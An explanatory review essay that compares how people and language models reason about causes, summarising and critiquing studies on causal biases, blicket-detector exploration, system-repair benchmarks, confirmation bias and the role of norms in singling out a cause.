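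The difference could still come from interpretation, if people allow for unmentioned causes and language models don't. Researchers could easily check this by telling both groups that there are no other causes, then that there are many. If interpretation explains the gap, the two groups' answers should move closer together under each instruction. Any remaining Markov violations among people would need another explanation, such as limited sampling. The researchers should allow for that when they fit the students' causal model, because two agents can have the same causal model and still give different answers.

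### Chains and common causes

People also misjudge causal strength, and a different experiment looked for this bias in language models. Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues (2024), in *Chain Versus Common Cause*, asked 323 people how likely one thing was to lead to another, such as how likely loan defaults were to lead to inflation. Some read about a chain in which high interest rates lead to defaults and defaults lead to inflation. Others read that defaults cause both inflation and something else, or read only about defaults and inflation. The link between defaults and inflation was the same in every version, so the ratings should have been the same too.

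People rated the link 8.7 points higher in the chain than in the common-cause story, and 7.5 points higher than when it appeared alone. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that the middle of a chain looks like a mechanism, which makes people trust it more. Both differences were statistically significant, but the *Bayes factors*, which compare how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference, were 0.71 and 0.86. Both values are below 1, so they slightly favour no difference.

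The researchers then gave the stories to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a German model called Luminous. They varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, and collected 100 answers at each setting. These were the average ratings:

| Story | Language models' average rating |
|---|---|
| Chain | 67.6 |
| Common cause | 64.9 |
| The link alone | 55.1 |

Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the models shared the human bias, and that people needn't learn it by acting on the world. But people rated the common-cause story about the same as the link alone, whereas the language models rated it nearly ten points higher. The models seem to have responded mostly to the presence of a third variable, with only a small extra preference for chains.

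The size of that preference also depended on temperature. GPT-4 showed no preference at a temperature of 0, and the models matched people best between 1.0 and 1.9. Keshmirian and colleagues compared answers by *earth mover's distance*, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match another. It doesn't measure the direction of the shift, so a larger distance at a high temperature may partly reflect noise.

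### Medicines that make no difference

People sometimes see a causal link where the data contain none, a mistake psychologists call the *illusion of causality*. In a typical experiment, people see records of patients who did or didn't take a medicine, with the same recovery rate in both groups, and then rate how effective the medicine is. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of three language models on 1,000 such sets of records, written as lists. The models had to answer with a number, where 0 meant "non-effective", 50 "quite effective" and 100 "totally effective".

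They also had the models write news headlines about 1,000 summaries of coincidental correlations, such as one between psychology degrees and the name Benny. Human coders then judged whether each headline claimed or suggested causation.

| Model | Average rating of useless medicines | Ratings of exactly 0 | Causal headlines, writing as a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.2 | 0% | 35.4% |
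| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5 | 12.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.8 | 28.5% | 28.9% |

An earlier study found that 22% of press releases written by people presented a correlation as a cause. This is only a rough human baseline, since those press releases described real research. The models' ranking also changed between tasks. Claude was the most careful with headlines and Gemini with medicines, so the results don't show a single tendency to infer causes too readily.

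In a follow-up under the same title, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) focused on the medicines. They asked the models about each set of records ten times and got similar averages. Their results at the models' default settings match the 2024 figures exactly, so the two papers share some data. The models gave slightly higher ratings to invented and unnamed medicines than to familiar ones, so they weren't just relying on knowledge that a drug such as paracetamol works.

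GPT-4o mini's ratings are hard to defend, but the wording of the question may explain part of the result for the other two models. In one published example, 13 of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did 3 of the 6 who didn't take it. The list of records begins with the 13 who took it and recovered. Someone who read "effective" as the share of treated patients who got better would answer 50, which was also the median rating for Claude and Gemini. Equal recovery rates in so few patients also don't prove that a medicine is useless, and the models couldn't answer that they didn't know.

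A third task in the 2024 paper has a clearer flaw. The researchers used stories about superstitions, such as broken mirrors bringing bad luck, in which the bad luck had started first or had a more ordinary cause. They then asked how likely the outcome was, given the supposed cause, and treated any answer above 0 as a sign of illusion. But people also have bad luck without breaking a mirror, so the correct answer is the usual rate of bad luck, which is unlikely to be 0.

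Neither paper tested people on the same lists as the models. Carro and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the results for medicines resembled those of human experiments, but in 2025 they decided that the methods were too different for a fair comparison. In human experiments, people usually see one patient at a time and often predict each outcome before learning it. These results show that three language models from 2024 misjudged useless medicines, but people would need to rate the same lists to establish whether the models did so more or less than people do.

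### Reading about a cake with no decorations

The reading-time study compares people and language models without asking either for a judgment. In *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*, Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023) wrote 21 stories about everyday activities. In one, a woman bakes a cake and later adds star-shaped sprinkles. Depending on the version, in an earlier passage she gets cake decorations, there are none, or decorations aren't mentioned. On average, about 74 words separate this passage from the sprinkles.

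Hong and colleagues timed 251 people as they read the later event. They took about 23% longer per character when the story had ruled out the event's cause than when it had stated the cause. Leaving the cause out didn't slow them significantly, presumably because they assumed it, for example that somebody who decorates a cake has decorations.

For the language models, the researchers used *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives each word. Earlier research had found that people read improbable words more slowly. The patterns in the two measures across the three versions of a story can be compared, although the measures aren't equivalent.

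Most of the models tested were small. Few of these reacted reliably to the contradiction, but several larger models did. The strongest result came from a version of GPT-3.5, whose surprisal was about 80% higher when the story had ruled out the cause than when the story had stated it. Hong and colleagues note that only this result would remain reliable if they corrected for the number of models they tested.

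Leaving the cause out had a very different effect on language models than on people. The same version of GPT-3.5 had almost as high a surprisal for the later event when the story omitted its cause as when the story ruled it out. In the cake story, GPT-3's average surprisal was 20.3 when the cake had decorations, 27.9 when the story didn't mention them and 28.0 when there were none. Across the stories, one smaller version of GPT-3 had significantly lower surprisal when the cause was ruled out than when it was omitted. Hong and colleagues suggest that the words "cake decorations" made the models assign a higher probability to sprinkles, even when the sentence explained that there weren't any decorations.

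This doesn't necessarily show a failure to use a causal model, even though having no decorations should prevent the sprinkles and simply not mentioning decorations shouldn't. A word can be surprising even when the event it describes is plausible. If the story doesn't mention decorations, the woman might do many other things next, such as light candles or slice the cake, and each of these makes sprinkles less probable as the next word. Hong and colleagues also asked their readers how sure they were that each event had happened. Asking language models the same question would show whether they give a low probability to the event itself or only to the words.

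## How people and language models investigate an unknown cause

People who judge probabilities in a story have already read what can cause what. An investigator has to find out, and their choice of experiments shows which explanations they have in mind. Suppose somebody wonders whether Ana's sprinkler reaches the lawn. Switching it on during a rainy night would be pointless, since the lawn will be wet either way. Somebody who waits for a dry night has evidently realised that rain could also wet the lawn.

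An investigator can reach the correct conclusion despite running poor experiments. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find the direct causes of an outcome by choosing observations and experiments within a fixed budget. Of six models given the same 15 tasks, the two weakest named exactly the right causes in 13% and 33% of tasks, although they had gathered enough evidence to rule in or rule out only 2% and 5% of the possible causes. Most of those correct answers must have involved some guessing.

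### What a test can teach

Much of this research uses versions of the blicket detector. Samiei and colleagues call the objects that start the machine "nexioms", a new word chosen so that people can't rely on what they may know about blickets. There are four objects, A, B, C and D, and two possible rules. Under the "any" rule, one nexiom is enough to start the machine, while under the "all" rule, every nexiom has to be on it. The nexioms could be any of 16 sets of objects, including the empty set, so with two rules there are 32 hypotheses.

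A good test rules many of them out. Its *information gain*, measured in bits, is

log2(N before / N after),

where N is the number of hypotheses that fit the evidence. Halving the number gains 1 bit, and getting from 32 hypotheses to one takes 5 bits. The measure treats the remaining hypotheses as equally likely, although a person may have a favourite.

If we assume that a machine without nexioms never starts, the possible first tests compare as follows:

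| Objects on the machine | Hypotheses left if it starts | Hypotheses left if it doesn't | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 23 | 0.86 bits |
| Two | 15 | 17 | 1.00 bits |
| Three | 21 | 11 | 0.93 bits |
| All four | 30 | 2 | 0.34 bits |

The best first test is to put two of the four objects on the machine, because this splits the hypotheses almost evenly. Putting all four on usually reveals very little, since nearly every hypothesis predicts that the machine will start. The value of a test also depends on the earlier ones. If A starts the machine by itself, testing A and B together would reveal nothing, because all nine remaining hypotheses predict that the machine will start.

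Now suppose A and B are the nexioms. The next table shows how many hypotheses remain after each of four tests, for two simple strategies.

| Strategy | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test each object alone | 9, 4, 2, 1 | 23, 18, 15, 13 |
| Test three objects, leaving out each one in turn | 21, 16, 13, 11 | 11, 6, 2, 1 |

Samiei and colleagues argue that "all" rules need more evidence because a single successful test leaves more possibilities open. That is true for someone who starts with single objects and adds more, but someone who starts with nearly every object on the machine and takes objects away can identify an "all" rule in four tests. Slow progress on "all" machines may therefore come from a habit of searching in one direction rather than from the difficulty of the rule.

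### A shared preference for "any" rules

Early language models could barely do these tasks. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that causal reasoning was the weakest area for Google's LaMDA, which largely failed to keep track of the evidence from blicket machines.

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the blicket detector into a text game. At each step, a language model put one object on the machine or took one off, and read whether the light came on. After at most 32 steps, it had to say which objects were blickets. Models of early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse when the light required all the blickets than when any one of them was enough.

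A program that always took the most informative step determined how every machine worked, and it needed a similar number of steps for both rules, so the "all" rule itself did not cause the difficulty. Some language models ruled out hypotheses more slowly than a program that moved objects at random.

Failures like these could come from choosing bad tests or from misreading the results. To tell which, GX-Chen and colleagues gave the language models the record of the ideal program's tests. All the models then did better on "all" machines, so bad tests were part of the problem. But only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse on "all" machines than on "any" machines. So most of the models had trouble with both choosing and interpreting tests.

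Adults also prefer the "any" rule. In earlier experiments, people watched a machine that clearly followed an "all" rule, then saw ambiguous results from new objects on the same machine. Four-year-olds tended to apply the "all" rule to the new objects, whereas adults went back to assuming an "any" rule. Most of the language models answered like the adults. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models learned the preference from text that adults wrote, but they didn't test this. The preference could also come from experience rather than copying, if most devices that people encounter respond to single causes.

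They also removed the preference by asking the model to propose many different hypotheses, deleting the duplicates, and telling it to choose tests that would rule out as many of the rest as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, the model did as well on "all" machines as on "any" machines. The model could evidently reason about "all" rules once one was on the list, so its earlier difficulty came mainly from which hypotheses it considered.

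### 306 adults and six language models

Samiei and colleagues ran the fullest comparison so far. They recruited 306 adults online and divided them into three equal groups. Active participants chose which combinations to test and when to stop. Each watcher saw the tests and results of one active participant. Each proposer also planned tests, but saw the results of a paired active participant's tests instead of their own. Within each group, 51 people faced an "all" machine and 51 an "any" machine. After the testing, the researchers explained the two rules for the first time and asked which one applied.

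On "all" machines, the groups did as follows:

| Group | Named exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 69% | 82% |
| Watching | 45% | 69% |
| Proposing | 12% | 57% |

Guessing the rule would give 50%. The watchers had the same evidence as the active participants, so the gap between them must come from choosing the tests. People who choose a test know which idea it was meant to check, but a watcher may have had a different idea in mind. The proposers' result is harder to interpret. Someone who proposes testing A and B, then sees the result of another person's test of C, may credit that result to the wrong objects. The proposers' low score may therefore show the harm done by mismatched feedback, and it is weaker evidence about the benefit of planning.

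Six language models did the active version, with 24 runs on each kind of machine. A full success meant naming both the right objects and the right rule.

| | "All" machines | "Any" machines | Average tests in successful "all" runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 10.9 |
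| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 12.0 |

The paper concludes that language models "still lag behind the top-performing human explorers" on "all" rules. But it defines top performers as people who got everything right, so they score 100% by definition. GPT-5 would also score 100% if we counted only its 22 successful runs. The definition also doesn't explain why the results include only six top performers for each rule, when 34 people met it on "all" machines alone.

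Without that selection, GPT-5 did better than the adults on both kinds of machine and needed slightly fewer tests when it succeeded. It solved 92% of "all" machines, against 67% for the adults. If GPT-5 and people were equally good at these machines, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because GPT-5's 24 runs covered only six different machines, four times each, at a setting that keeps its answers as constant as possible. The other five models did worse than the adults on "all" machines, though GPT-5 mini was close. So the results support the claim that most of the models tested lagged behind people, but not that all of them did.

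Language models and adults also made different mistakes. When a language model named the wrong objects, it usually misjudged only one object, while 16% of the adults on "all" machines got both the rule and the objects wrong. Some of these adults may have misunderstood the task or lost interest, which is less likely with a language model.

Samiei and colleagues also write that language models don't consistently gain from choosing their own tests. Their study can't show this, because the models chose their own tests in all 288 runs, so there was no comparison with models that only watched. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison, using hidden computer programs, artificial languages and equations. Like people, GPT-4o worked out more when it chose its own queries than when it received the same queries and results as finished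 data. But the finished data left out the notes GPT-4o had written on its current ideas while choosing, so the notes may have helped as much as the choosing.

Tests with simple machines no longer show differences between the best language models. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard "any" and "all" machine without help. The model's instructions described both rules from the start, which may help a model that tends to overlook one of them.

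### Repairing a failing system

Language models still struggle with harder tests. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulates systems such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward whose output has dropped. The language model can adjust about 25 controls and measure 26 signals, and it has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. The stories are realistic, but the researchers assign each control's causal role at random, so knowing about real greenhouses doesn't help much.

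The model never sees the true outcome, only a reported one that can be misleading. To pass, it must find a repair that achieves at least 90% of the improvement the best repair would bring. It must also correctly state which signal marks the hidden cause, which signals are merely correlated with the outcome, and in which direction each useful control works.

Averaged over three runs, GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the 54 systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Single runs varied a lot, with GPT-6.1 Sol passing in 43%, 22% and 31%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the openly available models passed in less than 4%.

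The same study includes simple causal questions that name the comparison to make, such as whether one variable affects another. The language models could also collect data for these questions, and nine of 17 got at least 96% right in at least one version of the test. In one version, GPT-6 Astra got only 62% right, possibly because it had just four turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the strongest on these questions but repaired almost nothing, which shows that answering causal questions and finding out what to ask are different skills.

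Chen and colleagues could check every experiment against the hidden system, so they could trace where each investigation failed. The table gives the percentage of systems in which a model reached each stage in its first run.

| | Tested a useful control by itself | Tested it in the right direction | Ran a working repair | Recommended a working repair | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
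| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a useful control, but often missed the right dose or a second control that the repair needed. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed at the start, and frequently couldn't explain the repairs it did find. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, because they typically fixed one cause and stopped. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that language models end their investigations too soon, and that making them check their conclusions for consistency helps.

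Part of the difficulty was remembering earlier results. At each turn, the models received only the latest result and their own notes, although they could run code on the stored data. When they received the whole history, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 41% to 56%, while GPT-6.1 Sol's didn't change. If a fuller record is enough to improve a model's pass rate, some of its original failures were failures of performance, not of causal competence.

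Nobody has given these systems to people, so we don't know whether a pass rate of 43% is low. An experienced engineer might even be at a disadvantage, since the controls often don't work as experience would suggest. The only comparison is with simple programs. One program, which ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them, found a working repair in 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The program had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory, and it was poor at explaining the cause. Still, a language model that barely beats such a simple rule isn't yet getting much from its causal reasoning when it looks for repairs. Models released since these tests may do better.

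### Changing one thing at a time

A good investigator also has to hold other influences constant. Suppose a pump makes a sprinkler run faster, but only by raising the water pressure. Switching on the pump doesn't show whether it acts on the sprinkler directly or through the pressure. To find out, the investigator has to switch on the pump while holding the pressure constant and check whether the sprinkler still speeds up.

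Liu and colleagues found that language models often skip this step. In the simpler of two sets of tasks, the researchers traced 94% of the errors they could classify to the choice of experiments, and few to the interpretation of the results. This figure partly follows from the method, since an agent that never runs the right experiment cannot misread its result. More convincingly, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the results of controlled experiments, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 tasks, compared with nine when the results came from uncontrolled experiments. When it chose its own experiments, it ran no controlled ones in any of 15 tasks, even when it was given the causal graph.

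A budget 125 times larger raised the model's success from 17% to 78%, mostly because it could test every candidate, but it still rarely held the other variables fixed. Instructions did more to change that. Three models that had never run a controlled experiment began to do so after reading a five-step procedure, and then found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra got all 15 tasks right without the procedure. The instructions therefore taught the other models the method but didn't make them equally good at using it.

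In another test, *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), language models claimed too many causal links. An established statistical algorithm recovered the true graphs better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 scored slightly below graphs drawn at random. Deb and colleagues describe the results as a way of calibrating their test, so the ranking may change. But claiming too many links fits Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that writers rarely mention when two things are unrelated.

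### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

People often test a guess by looking for cases that fit it. The psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Somebody who guessed "even numbers going up by two" might propose 8, 10, 12 and be told that it fits. But 1, 7, 50 also fits, because the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 eventually got it right.

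Psychologists call this habit *confirmation bias*. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured it in language models using Wason's ratio of tests that contradict the current guess to tests that fit it. People who were right at the first announcement had an average ratio of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the others. The researchers tested eight language models, three of them both with and without written reasoning. Without special instructions, the models' ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all of them mostly proposed triples that fitted their guess. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

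A low ratio isn't always a sign of bad reasoning, because a test that fits the guess can still refute it when the true rule is narrower, as the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets the answer no. Jhaveri and colleagues argue that the ratio is a fair measure in their study because most of their hidden rules were broad. Even so, written reasoning raised the model Qwen3-32B's success at finding rules from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

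They then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One was to propose a triple that is the opposite of the last one in some respect. The other was to look for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. In models that reasoned before answering, these instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. In models that answered immediately, the first instruction raised average success from 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%. Perhaps an instruction to look for counterexamples helps only if the solver can think of some before answering.

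Training can make the change last. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on tests the models had proposed under the "opposite" instruction. The fine-tuned models did better on blicket machines without the instruction, even though they had not trained on any machines. They did not do as well as when they were given the instruction. Number rules and blicket machines have little in common on the surface, so this is good evidence that at least part of the habit is general.

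### When the rule changes halfway

Real systems sometimes change while people are studying them. For example, a treatment can stop working because bacteria have become resistant. Alderete and colleagues built a blicket machine that also changed. At first it needed A and B together to start. After it had started a certain number of times, it silently switched to needing C, D and E.

They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two kinds of *scaffolding*, software around a language model that organises its work. The first was a plan with four stages: try single objects, try combinations, weigh the evidence, and check the conclusion. The second added a monitor, a smaller model that looked for signs that a previously reliable rule had stopped working. When the monitor found such signs, it added a stage for investigating the change.

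| Help | Correct overall | Correct among runs that saw evidence after the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 73% |
| Plan | 68% | 94% |
| Plan and monitor | 90% | 95% |

The plan helped the model work out the new rule but didn't improve its overall score. With the plan, the model tested more thoroughly and so triggered the rule change more often, but in 14 of 50 runs it then answered without testing again. With the monitor, this happened in only three runs. A model without help often answered before the rule had changed, when the scoring still counted the old rule as correct.

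The monitor sent the model a message that the rule appeared to have changed, which was much of what the model had to discover. The same scaffolding did not reliably help when the right objects worked only 70% of the time or when the order of the objects mattered, even though the monitor had messages for both cases. Alderete and colleagues also revised the test and the scaffolding over many rounds, using a single family of models. Their results show that a suitable prompt at the right moment can make a model reconsider a conclusion, but they do not show that the model would do so at the right moment without a prompt.

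### The comparison that is missing

Nobody has given people and current language models the same difficult investigations. The adults worked on a machine with four objects, which is now too easy for the best models, and the harder tests have no human baseline. We therefore can't say whether fixing one cause and overlooking a second is a weakness of language models or something most people would do if given 15 experiments and a page of notes.

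In a fair comparison, people and language models would do the repair tasks with the same budget and records, and with payment for working repairs. The people should include both ordinary adults and those who run experiments for a living, and all results should be reported, not just the best. Researchers could then swap the evidence, so that some people draw conclusions from experiments a language model chose, and some language models from experiments people chose.

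| | People draw the conclusion | A language model draws the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| People chose the experiments | 1 | 2 |
| A language model chose the experiments | 3 | 4 |

If the scores depended mainly on the row, people and language models would differ in how they choose experiments; if mainly on the column, they would differ in how they interpret results. People and GPT-4o both learn less from tests they didn't choose, so every conclusion in the table, including those in boxes 1 and 4, should come from a person or model that received the evidence without choosing the tests. Otherwise the effect of working from someone else's tests would look like a difference between people and models.

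## How people and language models pick out the cause of an event

Someone who knows everything that contributed to a forest fire may still have to choose which factor to call its cause. Psychologists call this choice *causal selection*. Removing the lightning, the dry leaves or the oxygen would have prevented the fire, but most people would say the lightning caused it. There is no generally accepted formula for the right choice, so researchers compare language models' answers with people's.

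Many philosophers have thought it unimportant that people single out one condition as the cause of an event. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis called singling one out "invidious discrimination". A causal model already supplies predictions, the effects of interventions and counterfactuals without singling out a cause. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that doing so helps people identify the factors most worth changing. For example, a student who fails a test could truthfully say that she would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second thought helps her with the next test.

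### The professor and the assistant

The best-known experiment, in Knobe and Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008), uses a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own, and she has repeatedly emailed reminders of this rule. In practice both groups take the pens. One Monday Professor Smith and an assistant each take one. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pen.

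If either of them had left a pen, she would have had one. The structural equation is Problem = 1 if Professor = 1 and Assistant = 1, and 0 otherwise. Swapping the two people leaves the equation unchanged, so it doesn't distinguish their causal roles. But on average, people agreed that the professor caused the problem (5.2 on a seven-point scale) and disagreed that the assistant did.

One explanation is that norms, meaning either rules or what usually happens, affect which counterfactuals come to mind. When people imagine how things could have gone differently, they tend to replace the unusual or forbidden part with what would normally happen. For example, they imagine the professor leaving the pens alone, which would have prevented the problem.

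A simple version of this idea also predicts when people should prefer the *normal* cause. Suppose lightning strikes on 10% of days, the leaves are dry on 90%, and a fire needs both. Lightning makes the difference on the 90% of days when the leaves are dry, while dry leaves make the difference only on the 10% of days with lightning. Now suppose instead that either lightning or a campfire is enough to start a fire, and people light campfires on 90% of days. Lightning makes the difference only on the 10% of days without a campfire, while the campfire makes the difference on the 90% of days without lightning. If both happen on the same day, people should give the campfire more of the credit.

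People seem to favour the abnormal cause when an outcome needs both causes, and the normal one when either is enough. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* reviews experiments with this result and reports the same pattern whether "normal" means frequent or permitted.

### The case for blame

The other explanation is that people who say the professor "caused the problem" are blaming him. In *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, Schwenkler and Sievers point out that English has many causal verbs besides "cause". For example, to take a pen is to make it leave the desk. If norms shape causal thinking in general, they might also affect how people use these verbs.

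They rewrote the pen story to leave out who took a pen, and varied whether the professor had permission. In a second story, Mrs Smith is late because she can't find her car keys, which her husband has left in a drawer. In a third, Alex and Benni each inject a mouse with half of a lethal dose, although one of them was supposed to inject an antidote. The table gives average agreement on a seven-point scale.

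| Statement | Act permitted | Act not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Professor Smith caused the problem | 3.70 | 5.32 |
| Professor Smith took a pen | 5.97 | 5.82 |
| Mr Smith caused his wife to be late | 2.64 | 6.14 |
| Mr Smith put the keys in the drawer | 6.68 | 6.81 |
| Alex killed the mouse | 3.65 | 5.80 |
| Alex injected the mouse with the poison | 6.00 | 5.56 |

Norms changed the answers about "caused" and "killed", which can express blame, but had no significant effect on "took", "put" or "injected". This is good evidence that norms don't affect every causal judgment, but weaker evidence that blame explains the effect. Whether the professor took a pen doesn't depend on what the assistant did, so the first explanation also gives no reason to expect norms to affect answers about "took". A further problem with the story about the keys is that in the permitted version Mr Smith had told his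 wife where he would leave them, so she had less excuse for not finding them.

Schwenkler and Sievers tried to meet the first of these objections with an animation. A circle and a square take turns jumping on a platform, and each jump bounces a triangle into the air. Finally both jump together, and the triangle flies higher than usual, falls and shatters. When the square had jumped out of turn, 39% of people said the square alone caused the triangle to break, compared with 1% when both shapes had permission to jump. The figures for "bounced the triangle into the air" were 15% and 8%, which didn't differ significantly. But each shape had already bounced the triangle alone several times, so either jump was enough for the bounce, whereas the break seems to have needed both. If the counterfactual explanation is right, people therefore have no reason to single out the rule-breaker for the bounce.

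Blame can't be the whole explanation, because nobody blames lightning. It also doesn't easily explain the reversal Woodward describes, since someone who breaks a rule deserves no less blame when another person's act would have been enough to cause the outcome. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, Bello and colleagues extended the research by having people watch videos and judge an outcome that hadn't happened yet, when there was no harm to blame anyone for. Both explanations could be partly right, with norms directing attention in general and blame adding to the effect when a person does something wrong.

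### Watching people imagine what would have happened

Billiard balls break no rules, so they show how people judge causes when blame is out of the question. In a study by Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017), *Eye-tracking causality*, people watched clips in which ball A hits ball B, and B then goes through a gate or misses it. According to their *counterfactual simulation model*, people judge whether A caused the outcome by imagining the scene without A:

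P(C → e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(C)).

C is the candidate cause, e is what happened, S is everything the person saw, and e′ is what would have happened without C. A computer program can estimate what would have happened without A by replaying the clip with A removed. It adds small random changes to B's direction from the moment the balls would have collided, because people can't predict B's path exactly. If B went through the gate in the clip but misses it in 80 of 100 replays, the model gives a probability of 0.8 that A made the difference. If B would almost certainly have gone in anyway, then according to the model A did not cause it to go in, even though A hit it.

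Ten people rated whether B would have gone through the gate without A, and another ten rated whether A caused B to go through or prevented it from doing so. The first group's ratings closely predicted the second group's across 18 clips, with a correlation of 0.92. How narrowly B actually hit or missed the gate made no significant difference to the causal ratings.

The eye movements suggest that people imagined the path B would have taken without A, and didn't just give answers that happened to fit the formula. Before the balls collided, 23% of the rapid eye movements of people asked about causes landed along that path. This was about the same as for people asked the counterfactual question (22%) and much more than for people who only had to judge how close B came to the middle of the gate (6%). Among people asked about causes, the model also better predicted the judgments of those who looked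 along that path more often.

These looks came before the collision, so people were predicting where B would go without A. Gerstenberg and colleagues argue that this was a sensible way to prepare for the counterfactual question. The difference between the groups was large, although the groups were small. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) sets out a later version of the model that also accounts for whether the cause changed *how* the outcome happened.

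### Measuring what moves a judgment

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models respond to the same features of a story as people do. They took 144 stories about causes from 20 psychology papers and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each. Two experts marked which of six factors each story contained, such as whether an event was normal, whether the person knew the consequences, and whether the outcome needed all the causes or only one.

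Overall agreement was low. Nie and colleagues labelled each story "yes", "no" or, if people were split roughly evenly, "ambiguous". GPT-4 matched people on 43% of the stories, while always answering "no" would have matched them on 35%. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

The method is to calculate an *average marginal component effect* for each factor, which is the average share of "yes" answers in stories with a feature minus the average share in stories with the opposite feature. If people say "yes" 65% of the time when the event in question is abnormal and 40% when it is normal, the effect of abnormality is 0.25. MoCa found an effect of roughly this size in people.

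This measure can distinguish between language models that have the same overall agreement with people. Suppose 50 out of 100 stories are about somebody who broke a rule, and most people say "yes" to 40 of those and to 15 of the other 50.

| | "Yes" to rule-breaking stories | "Yes" to other stories | Effect of rule-breaking | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.50 | – |
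| Model A | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Model B | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0 | 75% |

Models A and B have identical agreement scores. Model A answers "yes" exactly when somebody broke a rule. Model B's answers don't depend on whether a rule was broken, and it answers "yes" only to stories where people also answer "yes".

Text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, favoured abnormal events as causes more strongly than people did, while three small models showed no preference for them. People were more likely to name something as the cause when it broke a man-made rule than when it was merely unusual. GPT-4 shared this tendency, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT showed the opposite.

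Misreading the stories doesn't explain all the differences. When Nie and colleagues examined ten causal stories that each of four models had got wrong, the smallest model had misstated the facts in eight, and GPT-4 in none. After seeing a few examples, another GPT-3.5 model identified the marked factors with 85.5% accuracy. It could therefore usually recognise what mattered to people, though it may not have given each factor the same weight as they did.

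If abnormality raises ratings when an outcome needs both causes and lowers them when either is enough, averaging across the two kinds of story can hide both effects. A language model that had learned the full human pattern and one that ignored norms could then get the same score. Researchers should calculate the effect separately for each kind of story. They should also use pairs of stories that differ only in the norm, because stories from different papers differ in many other ways.

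### Adding a formal theory of causes

In *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models agree with people by giving them an explicit procedure. Part of the procedure comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal definition of the cause of a particular event. The simplest test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it, but this test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, but her throw fails the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without it.

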